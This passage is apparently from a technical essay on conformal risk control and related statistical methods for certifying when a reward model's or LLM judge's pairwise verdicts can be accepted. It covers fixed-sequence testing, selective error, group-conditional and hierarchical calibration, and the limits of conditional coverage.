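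*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the proof into two main steps. If the auditor also knew the new pair's loss, they could choose the lowest threshold $\lambda^*$ at which the average of all $n+1$ losses is at most $\alpha$. This threshold doesn't depend on the order of the pairs. Under exchangeability, the new pair is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss at $\lambda^*$ is the average, which is at most $\alpha$.

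The auditor can't compute $\lambda^*$, but the computed threshold $\hat\lambda$ assumes the worst possible loss for the new pair, so it is never lower than $\lambda^*$. Since the loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter,

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)] \le \mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\lambda^*)] \le \alpha$$

The first inequality is the only place where the proof needs a loss that never rises, a property called *monotonicity*.

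Risk-controlling prediction sets, a method from Bates and colleagues, give a high-probability guarantee for the same kind of loss. The auditor replaces the corrected average with an upper confidence bound, here Clopper–Pearson, and picks the lowest threshold such that the bound is at most $\alpha$ there and at every stricter threshold. With 1,000 pairs, $\alpha = 5\%$ and 95% confidence, the bound allows 38 accepted errors, compared with 49 under the corrected average, and the company accepts about 470 verdicts instead of 510.

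The auditor can check many thresholds without correcting for multiple testing because acceptability is monotone in the threshold, meaning that every threshold below some point is too loose and every threshold above it is acceptable. The procedure can select a threshold that is too loose only if the bound is wrong at the strictest of the loose thresholds, which happens for at most 5% of samples.

### Why the selective error is harder

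Many users care more about the selective error, since they see a verdict the system accepted and want to know how often such verdicts are wrong. It is a ratio:

$$R_{\text{sel}}(\lambda) = \frac{P(\text{accepted and wrong})}{P(\text{accepted})}$$

Raising the threshold reduces both the number of accepted pairs and the number of errors among them, so the selective error, which is the fraction of accepted pairs the reward model gets wrong, can rise or fall. Suppose the reward model overrates long answers and gives its largest score gaps to pairs where one answer is much longer. If it gets 15 of the 100 pairs with the largest gaps wrong but only 20 of the next 400, a threshold that accepts all 500 has an observed selective error of 7%, and a stricter one that accepts only the top 100 has 15%.

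Raising the threshold also reduces the number of accepted pairs. At a strict threshold, the auditor may be estimating the error rate from only 30 pairs, even if the held-out sample has 1,000.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Learn-then-Test, a framework from some of the same statisticians, does not require the risk to be monotone in the threshold. For each threshold on a grid, the auditor tests the hypothesis that the risk is above $\alpha$, and the company may use any threshold for which the auditor rejects that hypothesis. Together, the tests must have at most a probability $\delta$ of approving any threshold with risk above $\alpha$, so the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the selective error, each test can use the binomial formula from the group bounds, with the number of accepted pairs as the sample size.

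Running each test separately at 95% confidence and using the loosest threshold that passes does not give 95% confidence in the chosen threshold. For example, suppose the reward model is wrong on slightly more than 10% of pairs at every score gap, so no threshold meets a 10% target. The grid has three thresholds, which accept 29, 46 and 61 of the held-out pairs.

| Pairs accepted | Errors allowed | Chance that this test passes | Chance that this or a stricter test passes |
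|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 9.0% |

Each test is within its own error limit, but the auditor still has a 9% chance of approving a bad threshold, and a finer grid would raise that chance. The tests share data, so their error probabilities don't simply add up, but their errors coincide much less often than one might expect.

*Fixed-sequence testing* corrects this by setting the order of the tests in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure. In the example, the auditor can approve a threshold only if the first 29 pairs contain no errors, which has a 4.7% chance. In general, the procedure can't approve any bad threshold without passing the test at the first bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This holds even if the risk isn't monotone, and each test uses the full $\delta$.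 To certify a 10% limit, fixed-sequence testing needs 29 accepted pairs without an error, while Bonferroni on a grid of 100 thresholds needs 73.

The order in which the auditor tests thresholds affects which ones can be certified. A first threshold that accepts fewer than 29 pairs fails even if the reward model makes no errors on them, so the auditor should use separate, unlabelled pairs to choose a starting threshold that accepts enough. Confident errors are a more serious problem because the procedure stops at the first failure. With the reward model that overrates long answers, starting with the top 100 pairs would end the procedure before it reached the threshold that accepts all 500, which could pass a 10% limit. Testing just these two thresholds with a Bonferroni correction would find the one that passes.

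For the first reward model, with its three bands of score gaps, fixed-sequence testing lets the company accept about 455 verdicts with 95% confidence that the selective error is at most 10%.

### Marginal guarantees without monotonicity

Conformal risk control is usually less strict than these tests, so it would be useful to have a version for losses that can rise. Prinster and colleagues show that the obvious version fails. It picks the loosest threshold at which the corrected average is at most $\alpha$, provided every stricter threshold passes too. Their counterexample has three cases and four thresholds. With the losses rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a target of two thirds, it looks like this:

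| | Threshold 1 (loosest) | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 | Threshold 4 (strictest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 3 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two of the three cases, chosen at random, are the held-out sample, and the remaining one is the new case. The rule accepts a threshold if the two held-out losses add up to at most 1. If case 1 is new, every threshold passes on cases 2 and 3, so the rule picks threshold 1, where case 1 has a loss of 1. If case 2 is new, the rule picks threshold 2, and if case 3 is new, it picks threshold 3. The new case always has a loss of 1, which is 1.5 times the target.

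The trouble is that leaving a case out of the sample moves the threshold to exactly where that case does badly. Prinster and colleagues therefore limit how far the threshold can move. Suppose each case's loss changes by at most $K$ when $\lambda$ changes by one unit, and swapping one case in the sample for another moves the chosen threshold by at most $\epsilon$ on average. Then:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)] \le \alpha + K\epsilon$$

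With $K = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the risk can exceed the target by one percentage point. An auditor who knows $K$ can lower the target enough to offset the excess.

Angelopoulos (2026) proved related guarantees at about the same time. Prinster and colleagues say that neither result is a special case of the other. Their threshold is always at least as cautious as Angelopoulos's, but his proof uses a measure of how far the threshold moves when a case is removed. Stability under removal is generally more demanding than stability under swaps.

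Neither kind of stability solves the main problem with using the bound to accept verdicts. The loss from a wrong verdict jumps from zero to its full value when the score gap reaches the threshold and the company accepts the verdict. No finite $K$ therefore exists, and the theorem of Prinster and colleagues doesn't apply unless the auditor smooths the rule, for example by accepting borderline verdicts with a probability that rises gradually with the score gap.

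The method was tested on medical answers by GPT-3.5, which another model had split into separate claims. The system dropped claims with low confidence scores, and the loss was the fraction of the remaining claims that were false. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average loss stayed at or below every target, and the system kept at least as many true claims as it did with Learn-then-Test, often many more. This loss also jumps whenever the threshold passes a claim's confidence score, so I would treat the result as experimental evidence, not an instance of the theorem.

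### Two methods for pairwise judges

Most published work on accepting confident verdicts concerns language models prompted to compare two answers, but the statistics are the same for a reward model. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses fixed-sequence testing to set the threshold. It measures confidence by prompting the judge several times, each time with labelled examples from a different human annotator, and averaging the probabilities the judge gives to each answer. If a cheap judge isn't confident enough, the system passes the pair to a stronger one, and if the strongest isn't confident either, the system abstains.

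The target was 90% agreement with the human majority on summaries of Reddit posts, with 500 labelled pairs and $\delta = 10\%$. Over 1,000 random splits, the system accepted 55.7% of pairs on average and met the target in 90.8% of runs. When GPT-4's threshold was chosen from the observed error, without a test, GPT-4 accepted 57.7% of pairs but met the target in only 47.5% of runs. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, the system, using the test, accepted 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91.0% of runs.

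The written proof has a gap. It shows that the confidence bound is valid at any one threshold fixed in advance, then applies the bound to a threshold chosen from the data, which is the mistake in the example with 29, 46 and 61 pairs. The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails, so the fixed-sequence argument fills the gap for a single judge with a fixed grid. With several judges, the pairs used to calibrate the second judge depend on the threshold chosen for the first, which the proof doesn't address. Calibrating each judge on a separate sample would solve this problem.

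Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, aim for a marginal guarantee, because they consider confidence bounds and fixed-sequence testing too conservative. They ask the judge about each pair twice, with the answers in either order, and average the two probabilities, so that a preference for whichever answer comes first cancels out. (A reward model that scores each answer separately doesn't have this problem.) To avoid working with a ratio, they replace the selective error with a linearised loss:

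$$L(\lambda) = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha & \text{if accepted and wrong} \\ -\alpha & \text{if accepted and right} \\ 0 & \text{if not accepted} \end{cases}$$

If this loss averages zero or less, the selective error is at most $\alpha$. The method picks the loosest threshold at which the losses on the held-out pairs total $-1$ or less. With a 10% target, each correct verdict lowers the total by 0.1 and each error raises it by 0.9.

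Because the linearised loss isn't monotone, the usual step from the ideal threshold to the computed one can't be used. The proof skips the ideal threshold and uses exchangeability to equate the new pair's expected loss at the computed threshold with the expected average loss over all $n+1$ pairs at that threshold. This equality would hold for a threshold that treated all $n+1$ pairs alike, but the computed threshold depends only on the $n$ held-out pairs and was chosen because their loss was low there.

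The step fails for a judge that is wrong 20% of the time at every level of confidence. With ten held-out pairs and a 10% target, the losses can sum to $-1$ only if all ten verdicts are right, which has probability $0.8^{10}$, or 10.7%. If they are all right, the method accepts every new verdict, and otherwise it accepts none. The new pair's expected loss is $0.107 \times 0.1$, or about $+0.011$, while the expected average over all eleven pairs is about $-0.009$, so the two sides aren't equal. The theorem is also false, because 20% of the verdicts the method accepts are wrong, twice the promised rate. More labels don't fix this. With 1,000 held-out pairs, about one sample in six still gives a threshold that accepts some verdicts, usually for a small share of pairs, and 20% of those verdicts are wrong.

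The rule did much better than this in experiments by Badshah and colleagues, who used 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks, half of them for calibration, and four judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters. At a 10% target, the average selective error over 1,000 splits was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and benchmark. These judges were more accurate when they were more confident, and with 1,000 labels no single pair has much influence on the threshold. The rule itself largely explains why the averages are just below 10%. If it accepts 500 held-out pairs, it allows 49 errors, or 9.8%.

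| | *Trust or Escalate* (summaries) | *SCOPE* (Chatbot Arena) |
|---|---|---|
| Target for the selective error | 10% | 10% |
| Labelled pairs for calibration | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share of verdicts accepted | 55.7% | 43.0% to 58.3%, depending on the judge |
| Result | Target met in 90.8% of runs | Average error of 9.7% to 9.9% |
| Guarantee | High-probability | None, since the proof fails |

The shares of verdicts accepted can't be compared fairly because the judges and datasets differ. The results also measure different things. With about 500 accepted test pairs, chance alone moves the observed error by about 1.3 points, so an average error of 9.8% probably means that over 40% of splits exceeded 10%. On the reward model with three bands of score gaps, *SCOPE*'s rule would accept about 515 verdicts, against 455 for fixed-sequence testing. An auditor who has to sign a certificate should use fixed-sequence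 testing and accept the loss of about 60 verdicts. *SCOPE*'s rule seems fine as a heuristic for a developer who has plenty of labels and only wants a sensible default.

### Adding a second risk

A company may want helpful answers but also need to limit harmful ones. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) lets one model choose by helpfulness when its preference is strong and passes the other cases to a guardian, which is a more cautious model or a person. Conformal risk control sets the threshold for how strong the preference must be. The loss counts all cases, including those the guardian decides, so consulting the guardian more often never increases the loss, and the standard proof applies.

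They tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate human labels for helpfulness and safety. GPT-4.1 scored helpfulness, and the guardian always picked the reply with the lower severity label, from 0 to 3. The loss was the excess severity of the chosen reply over the safer one. (Since this can reach 3, $B$ should be 3 in the formula. Overman and Bayati state it with 1, but with 500 calibration cases this changes the result by only 0.004.)

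The average loss stayed within every budget over 30 splits. Dividing it by the share of cases that GPT-4.1 decided gives the average loss on those cases alone:

| Budget for excess severity | Decided by GPT-4.1 | Average loss, all cases | Average loss, cases decided by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.60 | 81% | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | 28% | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 0.10 | 8% | 0.08 | 0.98 |

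The last column rises as the threshold gets stricter because GPT-4.1's most confident choices are the worst for safety. Its confidence is about helpfulness, and in these cases the more helpful reply tends to be the more harmful one. The system meets its budget by letting GPT-4.1 decide less often, so it would be badly misleading to read the certificate as a guarantee about GPT-4.1's own choices.

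Overman and Bayati kept only the 3,552 cases in which the helpful and the safe reply differed, so the guarantee covers only such cases. In ordinary traffic, the guardian would probably be needed less often. As with dropped ties, a company can't recognize these cases in advance, so it would have to calibrate on ordinary traffic.

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) handles any number of risks when the company can rank them. Each response passes through filters in order, and the first one it fails determines what happens to it. The health company might send an answer to a nurse if its danger score is above one threshold, and otherwise add a warning if its uncertainty score is above another. Each action has a loss and a limit on that loss, such as "at most 10% of answers go to a nurse". Within these limits, the method tries to minimize the loss from answers that go out unchanged.

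The thresholds interact because a danger filter that lets more answers through sends more of them to the uncertainty filter, which may use up that filter's budget. Setting each threshold in turn from the observed averages does not account for the earlier thresholds having come from the same data, and Joshi and colleagues show that the resulting risks can be arbitrarily far above their budgets. They fix this by computing a second, more cautious version of each earlier threshold, with a slightly smaller budget, and using it to set the next threshold. The cautious version stands in for a threshold that treats all $n+1$ cases alike, which the proof of conformal risk control requires. With a single filter, the method is the same as conformal risk control.

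The guarantee is marginal and holds for every budget. Under extra conditions on the scores, little of each budget goes unused. With three filters, costs between 0.5 and 1, and 1,000 held-out cases, the third risk is at most 1.75 percentage points below its budget. In an experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF with two limits on safety and one on uncertainty, the measured risks were close to their targets. Learn-then-Test can also control several risks, with a high-probability guarantee, but it doesn't use the ranking and tends to be more conservative.

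### What abstention costs

A strict target can leave people to judge nearly all the pairs. On the MT-Bench benchmark, the strongest judge in *SCOPE*'s experiments accepted 54% of pairs at a 10% target but only 7% at a 5% target. If the acceptance rates were the same on the health company's log, nurses would have to judge about 23,000 of the 50,000 pairs at the 10% target and about 46,500 at the 5% target.

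The pairs that reach the nurses are also harder to judge than average. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each of 600 chatbot comparisons. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs the system accepted, and 82% on pairs where it abstained. One nurse's opinion is therefore less likely to match the majority view on these pairs, and the company may have to pay several nurses to judge each one.

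Better confidence estimates can reduce abstention. In the chatbot experiment with an 85% target, prompting the judges five times per pair instead of once raised the share of verdicts accepted from 60.9% to 63.2%, but more than quadrupled the cost of the model calls. The extra cost may still be worthwhile where an hour of a nurse's time costs more than thousands of calls.

Which error rate the company limits matters more. With the same 1,000 pairs, a 10% limit and 95% confidence, the company can accept about 455 verdicts if it limits the selective error, the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. If it instead limits accepted errors as a share of all pairs, it can accept about 640, which leaves the nurses with 360 pairs to review rather than 545. The looser limit is enough if the company uses all the verdicts together, for instance as training data, but it needs to limit the selective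 error if it shows individual verdicts to patients as reliable. Even with that limit, a company using a single threshold may accept most verdicts in one group and almost none in another.

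## Guarantees for many groups and their limits

A threshold can meet an overall limit and still fail badly in one group. Suppose the health company accepts 500 of 1,000 held-out verdicts, and 35 of those are wrong. The exact upper bound on the selective error is about 9%, so the threshold passes a 10% limit. Splitting the verdicts by language gives a different picture:

| | Accepted | Wrong | Selective error |
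|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 450 | 20 | 4.4% |
| Spanish prompts | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All prompts | 500 | 35 | 7% |

The certificate is correct, but the error rate for Spanish-speaking patients is about three times the certified limit. A larger sample would not help, because it would only tighten the bound on the average error rate.

### A separate threshold for each group

If every prompt belongs to exactly one group, the auditor can calibrate each group on its own cases, which researchers call Mondrian calibration. The auditor applies the conformal risk control formula to each group separately, using the group's number of held-out cases, $n_g$, as the sample size. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) proves that the expected loss on a new case from that group is then at most $\alpha$, for any bounded loss that never rises as the rule becomes more cautious.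 The proof adds only one step to the usual one, which is to show that cases from the same group remain exchangeable once the auditor knows every case's group. For example, swapping two Spanish pairs doesn't change which positions in the sample are Spanish.

In the example, the auditor might limit accepted errors to 5% of each language's pairs. With 100 Spanish and 900 English pairs in the sample, the formula allows 4 accepted errors in Spanish and 44 in English. The auditor therefore has to raise the Spanish threshold until at most 4 of the 15 errors are still accepted, but can lower the English threshold. The theorem does not apply to the selective error. To control that error, the auditor can run fixed-sequence testing in each group, using a share of $\delta$ for each.

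Aldirawi and Guo simulated three equally common groups, with a loss of up to 4 and a target average loss of 0.5. A single threshold gave an average loss of 0.497 overall but 1.091 in the hardest group. Separate thresholds for each group brought every group's average loss close to 0.5.

The groups can also depend on the label. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers, so its preference sets often miss the nurse's choice when the nurse prefers the shorter answer. The auditor can calibrate one threshold on the pairs where nurses preferred the shorter answer and another on the rest. The set for a new pair then includes "shorter is better" if that label meets the first threshold, and "longer is better" if that label meets the second. The sets have 90% coverage within both kinds of pair, even though nobody knows in advance which kind a new pair is.

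### The smallest group that can have a guarantee

Even if a group of $n_g$ cases has no errors, the formula requires $B/(n_g+1)$ to be at most $\alpha$, where $B$ is the largest possible loss. The group therefore needs at least $B/\alpha - 1$ cases. For a loss between 0 and 1, that is 19 cases for a limit $\alpha$ of 5% and 99 for a limit of 1%. With fewer cases, the method uses the most cautious threshold, which accepts nothing or returns every possible label.

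Aldirawi and Guo prove that this *support barrier* applies to any deterministic rule that uses only the group's own cases, not just to the formula. Suppose such a rule sees ten Spanish cases with no loss and picks a threshold below the maximum. Now take eleven cases in random order, ten harmless and one with a loss of 1 at that threshold. The bad case is the new one with probability 1/11. When it is, the rule sees ten harmless cases and picks the same threshold, so its expected loss is at least 1/11, or about 9.1%. The rule therefore can't guarantee an expected loss of at most 5% from ten cases. Borrowing information from other groups remains possible, but it requires further assumptions about how the groups resemble each other.

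High-probability guarantees need larger groups. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, give the condition as $(1-\alpha)^{n_g} \le \delta$, which is the zero-error rule again. The next table gives the smallest possible group for a loss of 0 or 1, with 95% confidence for the high-probability guarantees:

| Limit on the group's risk | Marginal guarantee | High-probability, one group | High-probability, eight groups together |
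|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 49 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 505 |

The guarantees in the marginal column need no correction for the number of groups, because each one concerns an average over samples. For the same reason, they are a weak basis for saying that every group is safe. If one group of 500 cases has a 48% chance of exceeding a 10% target, as in the opening section, the chance that at least one of eight separate groups of that size exceeds it is more than 99%, though most of the excesses would be small.

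The extra caution of the high-probability version can enlarge the prediction sets fairly little when groups are large enough. In the simulation with three groups, its sets averaged 2.39 labels, against 2.22 with the marginal method.

### Nested groups and HG-CRC

Small groups often belong to larger ones. In the health log, for example, questions about children's teeth belong to the larger group of questions about teeth. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, use such a hierarchy in their method, HG-CRC. Each group gets its own threshold if the auditor can certify one. The system first checks a new case against the threshold of its smallest group. If the case fails, or if that group has no certified threshold, the system tries the next larger group. It abstains if no group accepts the case.

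The larger groups handle only the cases on which the smaller ones abstained, and these cases are harder than average. HG-CRC therefore calibrates each group on the cases that reach it. It tries 100 thresholds and picks the loosest one for which the Clopper–Pearson bound on the selective error is at most $\alpha$, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of groups.

Salem and colleagues tested the method on language models answering 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, with a 10% limit and $\delta = 5\%$. They sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard by each model's confidence, and split them at random into calibration and test halves 500 times.

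They calibrated a single global threshold on an equal mix of the three difficulty levels and tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard. The error rate among answered questions exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. These failures concern the overall error rate after a change in the mix, which the next section covers, not error rates within a group. Ordinary separate thresholds for the three levels reduced both failure rates to zero, so the result isn't evidence for a hierarchy. When another model's confidence defined the difficulty levels, the global threshold failed in 31% and 36% of trials, and separate thresholds failed in 2%.

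Without a change in the mix, HG-CRC had no violations in 500 trials for these two models, but they answered far fewer questions:

| | Answered, global threshold | Answered, HG-CRC | Error, global threshold | Error, HG-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |

The loss is 37 percentage points for Qwen and 22 for Llama. About 11 of Qwen's 37 points come from the Bonferroni correction, and the rest from the hierarchy and calibration on leftovers. The error rate is 2% against a limit of 10%, which suggests the method is much more cautious than necessary.

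Salem and colleagues' main proof covers a *split* version of their method, which they don't use in their main experiments. It sets aside a separate part of the held-out sample for each level of the hierarchy, so the data that determine a group's leftovers are independent of the data that calibrate its threshold. The *in-sample* version uses all the data at every level. For this version, they add a term to each group's failure probability, based on how often one extra case would change a decision. They estimate this term at below 1% on average, but at up to 34% in the worst case on the science questions. With five groups, the worst case raises the bound above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. In a direct comparison on a two-level hierarchy, the split version answered only 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points fewer questions than the in-sample version.

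Even the split version has a gap in its proof. HG-CRC tests 100 thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes, so several bad thresholds each have a chance to pass, as in the earlier example with three thresholds. The Clopper–Pearson bound covers only a threshold chosen in advance. Adding thresholds can only loosen the final choice or leave it unchanged, contrary to the proof's claim that a finer grid can only tighten it.

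The global threshold, chosen in the same way, exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials, although $\delta$ was 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration sample, which can't be the explanation because a Clopper–Pearson bound is valid at any sample size. The search over thresholds probably contributes. The test itself probably does too, because each test half has its own sampling error and an unusually easy calibration half leaves an unusually hard test half. Fixed-sequence testing within each group would close the gap in the proof without more labels.

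The hierarchy also gives small groups weaker protection than it appears to. Suppose the skin group's own threshold accepts 100 verdicts, of which 8 are wrong. The parent's threshold then accepts 200 leftover verdicts from several topics, of which 16 are wrong. Those 200 include 20 about skin, of which 10 are wrong. Both thresholds have a selective error of 8%, but 18 of the 120 accepted verdicts about skin are wrong, or 15%. When a group relies on its parent's threshold, its guarantee holds only on average across the parent's groups, as when an auditor merges them.

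### Overlapping groups

Patients often belong to several groups that are not nested. A prompt can be in Spanish, concern pregnancy and come from someone over 40. The auditor could give every combination its own threshold, but ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations. A sample of 2,000 pairs averages about two per combination, far fewer than the 19 needed for a 5% limit.

A much better method is to calibrate each of the ten original groups on all its cases and apply to each new prompt the strictest threshold among the groups it belongs to. For prediction sets, this means returning the union of those groups' sets. Aldirawi and Guo prove that every group keeps its marginal guarantee. The Spanish threshold alone would keep the average loss on Spanish prompts below the target, and a stricter threshold on some of those prompts can only reduce the loss. Bounds for overlapping groups don't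 imply an overall bound, so the auditor should include the whole log as one of the groups.

They compared the approaches in a simulation with three yes-or-no labels, and so eight possible answers, 100 held-out cases and a target of 10% missed labels:

| | Missed labels in a rare group | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| One overall threshold | 12.1% | not reported |
| A threshold for each of the eight combinations | 0.5% | 6.30 |
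| Union of the groups' sets | 6.2% | 4.59 |

Calibrating every combination looks very safe only because most of its sets contain nearly every possible answer. The union is also conservative, but less so.

In direct calibration, the auditor computes the threshold each group needs, based on the loss of the complete prediction set, and applies the strictest one to everyone. This can help when groups depend on the label, because one group's set may add labels that reduce another group's loss. In one such simulation, direct calibration reduced the average set size from 1.58 to 1.31 labels.

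Direct calibration can also do badly, because the most difficult group determines the threshold for every group. Aldirawi and Guo tested direct calibration and the union on 2,428 retinal photographs with five grades of disease. Direct calibration returned an average of 2.52 grades per image, and the union returned 2.32. When they left only a quarter of the labelled images for calibration, the severe group usually fell below the support barrier. Direct calibration then returned nearly all five grades for every image (4.99 on average), while the union returned 3.77. For a reward model, most groups depend only on the prompt, and for such groups the union is never stricter than direct calibration with the same scores.

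### Adding up adjustments

The union uses only the strictest threshold, so it often covers more than the target. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) instead fits all the groups together. In one of its methods, whose formula *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) sets out, the threshold for the misfit is a base value plus an adjustment for each group:

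$$q(x) = a_0 + \sum_{G} a_G\,\mathbf{1}\{x \in G\}$$

If the base threshold is 1.8 points and the adjustments are 0.6 for Spanish and 0.3 for pregnancy, a Spanish prompt about pregnancy gets a threshold of 2.7 points. The auditor fits these numbers by quantile regression. For 90% coverage, the loss for each held-out case is 0.9 per point of difference if its misfit is above its threshold and 0.1 per point if it is below.

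If the auditor raises the Spanish adjustment slightly, each Spanish misfit above its threshold lowers the loss nine times as much as each one below its threshold raises it. These effects balance when a tenth of the Spanish misfits are above their thresholds. The same reasoning applies to each group's adjustment, so the best fit gives about 90% coverage in every group at once.

In a simulation with 20 overlapping groups, *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (2024) found that split conformal prediction had coverage below the target in the groups with variable outcomes and above it in the others. The regression came close to the target in all 20 groups, and its intervals had a similar average width.

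A *multivalid* method is also designed to give the right coverage among cases in a group that receive the same threshold, so that high coverage at one threshold cannot offset low coverage at another. One algorithm repeatedly finds the combination of group and threshold with the worst coverage and corrects it. *SimplexUQ* (2026) tested an adaptation of this algorithm on 12 prediction tasks. On 11 of them, average differences in coverage across overlapping groups were smaller than with a single threshold. *SimplexUQ* claims no finite-sample guarantee for its implementation.

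Balancing the held-out cases doesn't ensure 90% coverage on new ones, because the adjustments fit the held-out cases too closely. The theorem for the regression has a high-probability form, but it requires assumptions about the distribution of misfits, and its error term shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size. In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) found in simulations that the regression's coverage was noticeably too low with one adjustment for every 10 or 20 cases.

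Their remedy is to include the new case in the regression. For each label the new case might have, the auditor adds the corresponding misfit to the held-out ones, refits the regression, and keeps the label if its misfit is at most the fitted threshold. The actual label now enters the regression in exactly the same way as the held-out labels. Since the regression balances all $n+1$ cases and they are exchangeable, the guarantee extends to the new one:

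$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{covered} \mid x \in G) \;\le\; 1-\alpha + \frac{\text{number of groups}}{(n+1)\,P(G)}$$

The lower limit on coverage holds for any distribution, but the upper limit holds only if the misfits have a continuous distribution. With eight groups and 2,000 held-out cases, a group that makes up a fifth of the log has coverage between 90% and 92%. For a group that makes up 2% of the log, the upper limit is above 100%, so that group's sets could still be very wide. Gibbs and colleagues also describe an efficient algorithm that avoids a separate fit for every label.

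The same proof covers more than groups. For any function $f$ in the class that the regression uses, Gibbs and colleagues aim for:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,(\mathbf{1}\{\text{covered}\} - (1-\alpha))\big] = 0$$

If $f$ is always 1, this is ordinary marginal coverage. If $f$ is 1 for Spanish prompts and 0 for others, it is coverage on Spanish prompts. If $f$ is the length of the prompt, it is coverage under a distribution that reweights each prompt in proportion to its length. A randomized version achieves the equality exactly.

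However, the class of adjustments has to be small relative to the sample. With more adjustments than cases, the regression can match every misfit perfectly, so the sets contain every possible label. Gibbs and colleagues can use richer classes by penalizing complicated fits, but they then have to estimate how far coverage departs from the target. All these guarantees are marginal over held-out samples, and the groups must depend only on the prompt and answers.

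### Why no method can cover every individual case

A patient would like 90% coverage for their own question, whatever group it belongs to. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that rules out any useful guarantee of this kind. Any method that achieves such coverage for every distribution gives intervals of infinite expected length at almost every case that has no chance of being repeated exactly.

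To see why, suppose a method usually gives a question about a rare drug interaction an interval from 6 to 8. Suppose a second population of questions is identical except in a tiny region around this question, where nurses always give a rating of 2. If the region is small enough, the held-out sample almost certainly contains nothing from it, so it looks like a sample from the first population and the method still usually returns 6 to 8. To avoid failing in the second population, the method would have to include 2 in its interval for this question at least 90% of the time. The same argument applies to every other rating.

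On a scale from 0 to 10, the average interval must then be at least 9 points wide. For a preference between two answers, the set must contain each answer at least 90% of the time, so it contains both at least 80% of the time. A method could meet the requirement without using the question, by returning the whole scale 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

The impossibility comes from making no assumptions. If similar questions have similar distributions of ratings, an auditor can learn from neighbouring cases, but the guarantee then depends on how well that assumption holds. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median rating of an individual case.

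Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, including groups nobody has specified. Raising overall coverage to 99.5% achieves this, because even if every miss falls in one group with a 10% share, the intervals miss only 5% of that group. Barber and colleagues prove that this gives essentially the best average width any distribution-free method can achieve when cases never repeat exactly. For a reward model that is right on 75% of pairs, 99.5% coverage means that at least 24.5% of the prediction sets contain both answers, and usually far more.

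Useful guarantees become possible again when the auditor restricts which groups count. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a collection of groups by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the groups can divide in every possible way. They find that when the groups can divide almost every set of $2n+2$ cases in every possible way, the brute-force approach is again essentially the best one whose guarantee holds for all exchangeable data.

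This limit matters for language models, which represent a text as a list of thousands of numbers. Suppose an auditor wants a guarantee for every group that a linear rule can pick out from a list of 4,096 numbers. The VC dimension of these groups is 4,097, which exceeds the limit of 4,002 for 2,000 held-out cases, so by the theorem no method can do better than brute force. The limit is not an obstacle if the auditor only wants guarantees for eight named topics.

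### Groups found after looking at the data

Auditors often notice a bad group only after seeing the results. In the audit of eight topics, if the auditor had planned to compare mental health with symptoms, the reward model's error rate was between 1.7 and 20.8 points higher on mental health. If the auditor picked these topics because their error rates stood out, the bounds must hold for every pair they might have picked. That requires an upper and a lower bound for each topic, or 16 bounds, each with a failure probability of $0.05/16$. The lower bound on the gap is then the lower bound for mental health (21.1%) minus the upper bound for symptoms (22.8%), or −1.7 points, so the audit no longer shows that the reward model is worse on mental health.

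An auditor who can list all the groups of interest in advance can search them freely after applying this kind of correction. The number of extra cases needed is moderate even for long lists. With 1,275 groups, showing with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is at most 5% takes 198 cases with no errors, compared with 59 for a single planned group.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a method that also allows infinite collections of groups and takes advantage of their overlap. It uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the held-out cases. For each new sample, the auditor records the largest difference between the new and original results in any group, after scaling for group size. The 95th percentile of these maxima determines how much to widen the bounds. Estimates for two groups that share most of their cases tend to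 have similar errors, so the two groups raise the maximum less than two separate groups would.

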